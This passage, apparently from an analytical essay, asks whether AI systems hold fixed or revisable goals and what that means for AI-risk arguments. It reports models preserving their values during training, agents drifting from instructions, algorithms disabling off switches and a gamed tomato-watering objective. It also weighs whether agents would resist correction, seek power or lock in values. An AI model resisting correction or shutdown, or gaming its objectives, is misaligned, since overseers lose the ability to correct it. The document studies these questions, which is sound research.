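Drift can also come from the values a model learned in training. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) gave coding agents instructions that favoured one value over another, such as efficiency over security. The paper names three potential factors in drift: how well the instruction matches the agent's values, pressure to abandon it, and the context that accumulates during the task. It also cites preliminary results from earlier work, in which agents were more likely to drift from a goal that conflicted with their values. Arike and colleagues similarly found that their emails worked best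 when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty. An agent that drops an instruction for such a reason may still have very stable underlying values, because it is acting on the same trained disposition as before. If so, neither simple model describes how the agent treats the instruction, because the instruction was never its final goal.

### Habits and stored goals

The trading agents' behaviour could come from a habit or from a representation of the goal. Psychologists distinguish the two in animals with a test called reward devaluation. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) gives the example of a rat that has learned to find water in a maze, after which the experimenter moves the water. The rat was probably guided by a goal if it stops going to the old place after very little further training, and was probably following a habit if it keeps going there.

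A similar test, which makes a trading agent switch goals, produced mixed results. In Menon and colleagues' longer runs, most newer models put new money into profitable stocks once profit became the goal, but failed to sell the low-emission stocks they already held.

A language model could pass this test without storing the goal in its weights, because the goal is written in the prompt, where the model can reread it. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a 2026 paper hosted by the machine learning conference ICLR, proposes tests based on intervention to distinguish the appearance of a goal from a mechanism that stores the goal and keeps it stable.

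A similar experiment on a trained goal might have three steps. Researchers would first find a pattern of activations that they think encodes the goal. To test whether the system stores the goal, they would then alter the pattern and check whether behaviour changes across many tasks that share the goal but require different actions. Finally, to test whether the system protects the goal, they would watch whether it restores the original pattern when it can. A thermostat would count as storing a goal by this test but not as protecting one, because it never turns its dial back after someone changes it.

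Bozoukov and colleagues' vectors are a small step in this direction. Adding a vector from the lottery setting changed how a model described its attitude to risk but had little effect on how it described its code. We would expect this from a local tendency, and it gives no sign of a single goal behind both.

### Changing a trained disposition

Unlike a long context, fine-tuning can change how a model tends to act in every later conversation. Vaugrante and colleagues had GPT-4.1 models choose between courses of action in hypothetical situations. The original models showed no measurable harmful intentions. After training on 800 wrong trivia answers, they scored 0.92 for harmful intentions on a scale from 0 to 1, and retraining on correct answers lowered the score to 0.09.

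The models' behaviour was harder to repair than their stated intentions. Measured harmfulness in the largest model rose to 0.80 and then fell to 0.18, but the two smaller trivia models did not fully recover. The smallest model trained on insecure code became slightly more harmful after retraining on secure code. A developer who relied on these models' stated intentions would have overestimated how well the repair had worked.

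These dispositions were clearly not stable under training. This does not show that the models lack a self-model, because a self-aware agent that wanted to preserve its goals would have changed just as easily if it had no opportunity to interfere with training.

### Attitudes to being modified

Some models have acted during training to preserve their current values, which Arike and colleagues note raises the possibility that advanced models have goals beyond those in their prompts. Of the language model results described here, this behavior in training is the closest match to a self-aware agent that preserves its goals.

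*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes a way to measure a model's attitude to being modified. In one scenario, a maintainer proposes to permanently end one attribute of the model's deployment, and the model approves or rejects the proposal. Everything else stays the same, including performance and reliability. In another scenario, someone is preparing a second deployment, and the model ranks the attributes by how important they are to keep. The study compares five base models with variants trained to hold different ideas of what they are and what would count as their end.

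Ruling out differences in performance matters because a model might otherwise reject a change only to avoid becoming worse at its job. Such instrumental reflection would show little about whether the model values the attribute for its own sake. The comparison between variants also tests an assumption behind the simple models. If resistance depends on which self-concept a model has learned, then intelligence alone does not determine whether it becomes a goal-preserver, and developers can influence the outcome. However, refusing a change in a written scenario has no consequences for the model, and may not predict what it would do if it had real control over the change.

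Some models are quite selective when they make the changes themselves. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet rejected 71.6 and 68.2 per cent of their own drafts, respectively. They may have been checking quality rather than preserving their goals, since they also ran more side-by-side comparisons than the other models. GPT-4o preferred to keep elaborating, and Grok accumulated values while keeping its identity.

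Language models that were completely free to choose how to change themselves settled into a stable version more often than those given directions. Neither simple model is needed to explain this stability, because a language model that kept writing the same popular description of a good AI assistant would give the same result, whether or not it was trying to protect anything.

### Reflecting on conflicting values

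A model's priorities can change without training or deliberate self-modification, just because the question has become more concrete. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compared how ten models ranked ten basic human values on an abstract questionnaire and in scenarios where they had to choose between values. The models' priorities shifted between the two, and on average 7.8 of the ten models moved the same way on each value. If each model had moved up or down at random, the average would have been about 6.2.

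All ten models moved the same way on tradition and on benevolence, but they split evenly on achievement and on security. An agent with one unconditional ranking of values should give the same ranking in both settings, so this result fits poorly with the self-aware goal-preserver, though that agent's goal could contain conditions. The result fits better with goals that depend on context. It does not show that the models lack self-models, since people also endorse principles that they set aside in particular cases.

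*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) concludes that reasoning before acting can fail to bring a model's actions into line with its stated values. In its test, the model first states its position on each of ten values: whether it would encourage, discourage or stay neutral on that value when advising a user in a given situation. It then gives the advice twice, first immediately and then after four steps of written reasoning. The paper compares the stated positions with both versions of the advice.

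This casts doubt on the hope that a model will notice and resolve its own conflicts if it thinks for longer. But the model in this experiment reasons about what to tell a user, and takes its values as given. To test reflection on final goals, researchers would have to show a model the conflict between its stated values and its advice, and ask which of the two it would change. They would then have to store its decision in some way and check in new conversations whether its behaviour had changed to match.

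## Which conclusions about AI risk depend on the simple models

Current language models fit neither simple model closely. The simple models may still be useful, because scientists often learn about real things from models they know to be false. Philosophers call the use of such models idealisation, which *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) defines as the intentional introduction of distortion into scientific theories. A physicist may treat an ice rink as frictionless, and an economist may assume that everyone is fully rational. Whether the distortion does harm depends on the conclusion one wants to draw.

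### What an idealised agent can establish

Elliott-Graves and Weisberg (2014) argue in *Idealization* that there are several types of idealisation, each with its own justification. Writers on AI risk use simple agents for at least three purposes, which also need different kinds of support.

One purpose of a simple model is to prove that something is possible, and for that the model only has to be consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* notes that some models provide a proof of principle without accurately describing any actual system. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent proves in this way that a planner that always keeps its goal is possible.

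Researchers can also use simple agents to isolate one mechanism. Everitt and colleagues' three agents differ only in how they evaluate a change to themselves, so any difference in their behaviour must come from that. Applying the result to a real machine requires evidence that the machine evaluates changes in one of these ways and that nothing else outweighs the effect.

Prediction needs the most support, because the real system has to resemble the model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a prediction would be justified if a system's behaviour got closer to the ideal system's behaviour as the system itself got closer to the ideal. This condition can fail for agents that rewrite themselves. A perfect realistic agent never gives up its goal, but in the example based on Tětek and colleagues' results, a paperclip machine with a small tolerance for error might stop production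 after 42 steps, and one a hundred times more careful might still stop after 86. The perfect agent may therefore be a good guide to what a careful machine does next but not to what it does much later.

Nobody has a fully realistic model of a superintelligence to compare the simple ones with. In *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, Luo and Chua (2026) use examples from physics to argue that people can check an idealised model without reversing all its distortions. For AI, researchers can change a single assumption, such as the fixed goal, and see which conclusions still hold.

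### Why assume a fixed goal

A fixed goal makes an agent much easier to analyse. To work out what the agent will do, one needs to know its goal, its beliefs and its options. If it can revise its goal, one also needs to know how it does so, and there is no good theory of that yet.

Assuming a fixed goal also helps show that a capable mind can have a bad goal. Without that assumption, someone could always object that a cleverer machine would have noticed its mistake. This argument does not require real machines to have fixed goals.

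Defenders of the simple models add that many arguments about risk may not depend on the assumption of a fixed goal, since a mind with shifting goals would still seek resources and survival. The assumption would then be a harmless simplification, like treating a planet as a perfect sphere to calculate its orbit.

Some writers go further and predict what real systems will do. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) say the arguments and case studies they cite strongly suggest that self-preservation and power-seeking will emerge whatever goal an AI starts with. Supporting that prediction requires showing that the systems people build will resemble the agents in the arguments.

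### From useful to catastrophic

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that nobody has shown this. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often treat as one:

- *Goal Realization:* some things, such as money, would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- *Goal Pursuit:* a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
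- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:* they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose power.

The argument that AI will disempower humanity depends on the third claim, but most defences of instrumental convergence begin with the first. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Even people who do pursue money rarely want to rule the world.

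A paperclip maximiser has no such scruples, and will rob a bank if doing so would lead to more paperclips. The simple model therefore largely closes the gap between the three claims by giving the agent only one goal. Whether that goal is fixed makes no difference here. An agent that cared only about paperclips this year and only about staples next year would be just as willing to rob banks in both years.

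Thorstad argues that misalignment comes in degrees, so a misaligned system need not lack the scruples that hold people back. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous. To threaten humanity, a system would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that it would accept human disempowerment to get it.

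Thorstad grants that designers can specify a goal badly. In one experiment, an agent that was supposed to keep the number of visibly dry tomatoes low put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. In a thought experiment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a superintelligence that wants to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad put Russell's case to GPT-4o, which refused to consider the plan and explained that the point was to save lives and prevent suffering.

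GPT-4o's answer is weak evidence about a superintelligence's motives, because models do not always act on the values they state, and an agent can understand an objection without caring about it. But it does weaken Russell's story as a prediction. His machine goes wrong because it takes a short instruction literally, and even an older language model can identify what the instruction leaves out.

### Counting the goals that favour power

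Several researchers have tried to replace the informal argument with a proof. Alexander Turner and colleagues published one of the best-known theorems in 2021. As a simplified example, suppose an agent can either shut down, which leaves it in a single state for good, or enter a room where it can settle in any of three other states. If one assigns four different rewards to the four states at random, shutdown gets the highest reward a quarter of the time. In the other three quarters of cases, a patient agent does better by entering the room.

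Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland has 97 states and the room still has three, the same reasoning implies that the agent will choose Dreamland 97 per cent of the time. If that is right, designers have an easy way to make agents safe. But a sophisticated agent would more likely see that the 97 states are practically the same and value them all alike. In that case, the number of states is a poor predictor of what the agent will do, both here and in Turner's original problem.

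The theorem also counts rewards that the agent does not have. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the options produces many more possible criminals, but neither change makes Thorstad more likely to commit a crime. To apply the theorem to a real agent, one would have to show that its training could easily have given it the swapped values.

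These objections show that the arguments fall short, not that AI will leave people in control. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) thinks there is some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals. He defines power by the range of outcomes, and of probabilities of outcomes, that an agent can bring about. For several versions of this definition, he proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position.

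It is often impossible to say which of two positions is more powerful. Suppose, in an example adapted from one of Tarsney's proofs, that there are ten possible outcomes and an agent must choose between two positions. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise any one outcome's chance to 25 per cent, leaving the others at about 8 per cent each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome will choose the first position, while an agent that likes only one will choose the second. Nobody can predict which position an agent will choose without knowing more about its goals.

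This matters less if an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome almost for certain. Tarsney argues that most expected-utility maximisers would find such power attractive, unless they already expected to do very well without it or would have to give up too much to pursue it. If many powerful agents compete, as people do now, an agent's best course will depend much more on its particular goals.

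### Five risks and three agents

The table compares five common claims about risk. It takes each agent to be very capable and able to act in the world.

| Risk claim | Agent without a self-model | Self-aware agent with a fixed goal | Agent that revises its goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful side effects | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless it repairs its goal in time |
| Resource seeking | Yes, but not to improve or protect itself | Yes | Yes, though it may plan less far ahead |
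| Resistance to correction | Only by accident | Yes, if it can interfere cheaply enough | Sometimes |
| Locked-in values | Only if nothing disturbs the goal | Yes, if it gains enough power | Only if its goals settle |
| Unpredictable change of values | Yes, by accident | No, apart from errors | Yes |

The conclusion about harmful side effects depends least on the simple models. Russell's cancer machine would not need a self-model to carry out its plan, because no step in the plan refers to the machine. Bengio and colleagues warn that more computing power can make a small ambiguity in a goal much more harmful, because the AI searches harder for plans that exploit it. An agent that revises its goals might correct the ambiguity, but perhaps only after causing the harm.

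Lacking a self-model can still help in a system that does not act. Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that answers questions instead of pursuing goals. It can make predictions about an imaginary world in which it does not exist, so an election forecast, for example, would not account for its own influence on voters. This makes the system less likely to choose answers for their effects, whereas a paperclip machine without a self-model would still be trying to change the world.

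### Resources for an agent that may change its mind

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) describes an earlier model in which an agent moves resources between regions of the universe. Suppose the agent gives a weight of 1 to the region where people live and 3 to another region. It gains 2 units of value for each unit of resources it moves from the first to the second, so it moves them all. The agent is not in any of the regions, so this result does not require a self-model. But an agent without a self-model could not see that more computing power would improve its own decisions, or that it has to survive to make them.

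Thorstad objects that designers would give the human region a high weight, and then the agent would move resources towards people. This objection is good if designers can set the weights directly, but less convincing for a trained system, which may learn different weights from the ones its designers intended.

An agent that revises its goals will usually need resources for each of them, but it may be less willing to invest. If it expects to lose interest in steel after a year and judges everything by its present goal, it has little reason to build a mill that takes three years to pay for itself. If it also cares about its later goals, it has a reason to collect money and energy now, because these will be useful whatever those goals are.

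### Resistance to correction

An agent without a self-model has no reason to stop people from installing a new goal, but it may still get in their way. Some of the algorithms in Langlois and Everitt's experiments learned to disable an off switch because this earned them more reward. Similarly, a paperclip machine might lock the factory doors because visitors slow production, which would also keep out engineers who came to reprogram it. It would not try to stop them from changing its code over the network.

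The case for expecting resistance to correction is much stronger for a self-aware agent with a fixed goal. To resist, the agent must still recognise the correction in time, be able to interfere, and expect to lose more from the correction than from interfering. An agent whose final goal includes accepting correction would be an exception.

Turner and colleagues' theorem covers only shutdown, not this kind of resistance, because the reward function in their model never changes. As Thorstad notes, an agent may seek power in Turner's sense because it wants to save the whales. An agent that avoids shutdown for that reason may be a nuisance to its owners without threatening humanity. Resistance is most dangerous when the agent is already doing harm, because people then lose the simplest way to stop it.

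Dropping the assumption of a fixed goal weakens the case for resistance. In the earlier example of a precaution worth 20,000 paperclips, the machine would keep its goal unless somebody changed it. If there is an even chance that it will soon stop pursuing paperclips anyway, the precaution is worth only 10,000, and the machine will no longer take it if that means making 15,000 fewer paperclips.

An agent that revises its own goals may still resist when others try to change them. Similarly, a scientist who has changed fields twice may refuse surgery that would make her want to be an accountant. She is open to changing her mind for reasons she accepts, and surgery does not give her any. The agent may draw the same distinction, and its developers might then have to persuade it instead of retraining it. It may also resist being switched off, particularly if it expects its later goals to be better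 than its present ones.

### Values that last and values that change

To lock in its values, an agent must keep its goal and gain enough power to impose it. An agent without a self-model might do this by luck, if its goal happened to survive and nobody was left to change it. But it would take no precautions to protect its goal. If that goal were to make paperclips, for example, it might damage its own code to make a few more. A self-aware agent with a fixed goal is much more likely to lock in its values, although it would still have to build successors it could trust to keep that goal.

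An agent that keeps revising its goals will not lock in any particular values, but humanity could still be disempowered. Thorstad cites Bales's distinction between several kinds of disempowerment, including losing the ability to influence the key decisions that shape civilisation. Humanity could permanently lose that influence to an agent whose values changed every ten years. The agent's goals could also settle eventually, or it could build a separate machine with a fixed goal.

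The model makes unpredictable change nearly impossible for a self-aware agent with a fixed goal. This makes the agent more predictable only to someone who knows its goal. Developers who misunderstand the goal might see the agent's behaviour change abruptly when it gets a chance to act differently, and wrongly conclude that its values have changed.

If an agent revises its goals, understanding its present goal correctly may not be enough. Developers could test it thoroughly and miss a problem that has not yet developed. They would also need to know what the agent might conclude after more experience or a long argument, and their tests may not include either. An agent without a self-model may also change after passing its tests, but it would do so by accident rather than because of a conclusion it had reached.

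### Whether a changeable goal is safer

If an AI's goal can change, people have more chances to correct it, but it also has more chances to go wrong. Suppose one machine has a fixed goal that nobody can correct, and there is a 10 per cent chance that this goal is dangerous. A second machine starts with a safe goal but has a 2 per cent chance each year of adopting a dangerous one, and people correct half of these changes before they do serious harm. The chance that the second machine has caused serious harm is also about 10 per cent after ten years, and rises to about 18 per cent after twenty.

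These numbers are invented, and other choices would favour the second machine. If people corrected nine dangerous changes out of ten, its risk after twenty years would be only about 4 per cent. Reflection might also repair a bad goal that the developers had missed. So even if we found that real systems lack fixed goals, we would not know whether they are safer unless we also knew how often their goals change for the worse and how often people can intervene in time.

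A machine with a fixed goal also needs different precautions from one whose goal can change. If the goal is fixed, developers have their best chance to correct it before deployment, since the machine may resist them afterwards. If the goal can change, a good test result before deployment is weaker evidence of how the machine will behave later, so developers have to keep testing it for as long as it runs.
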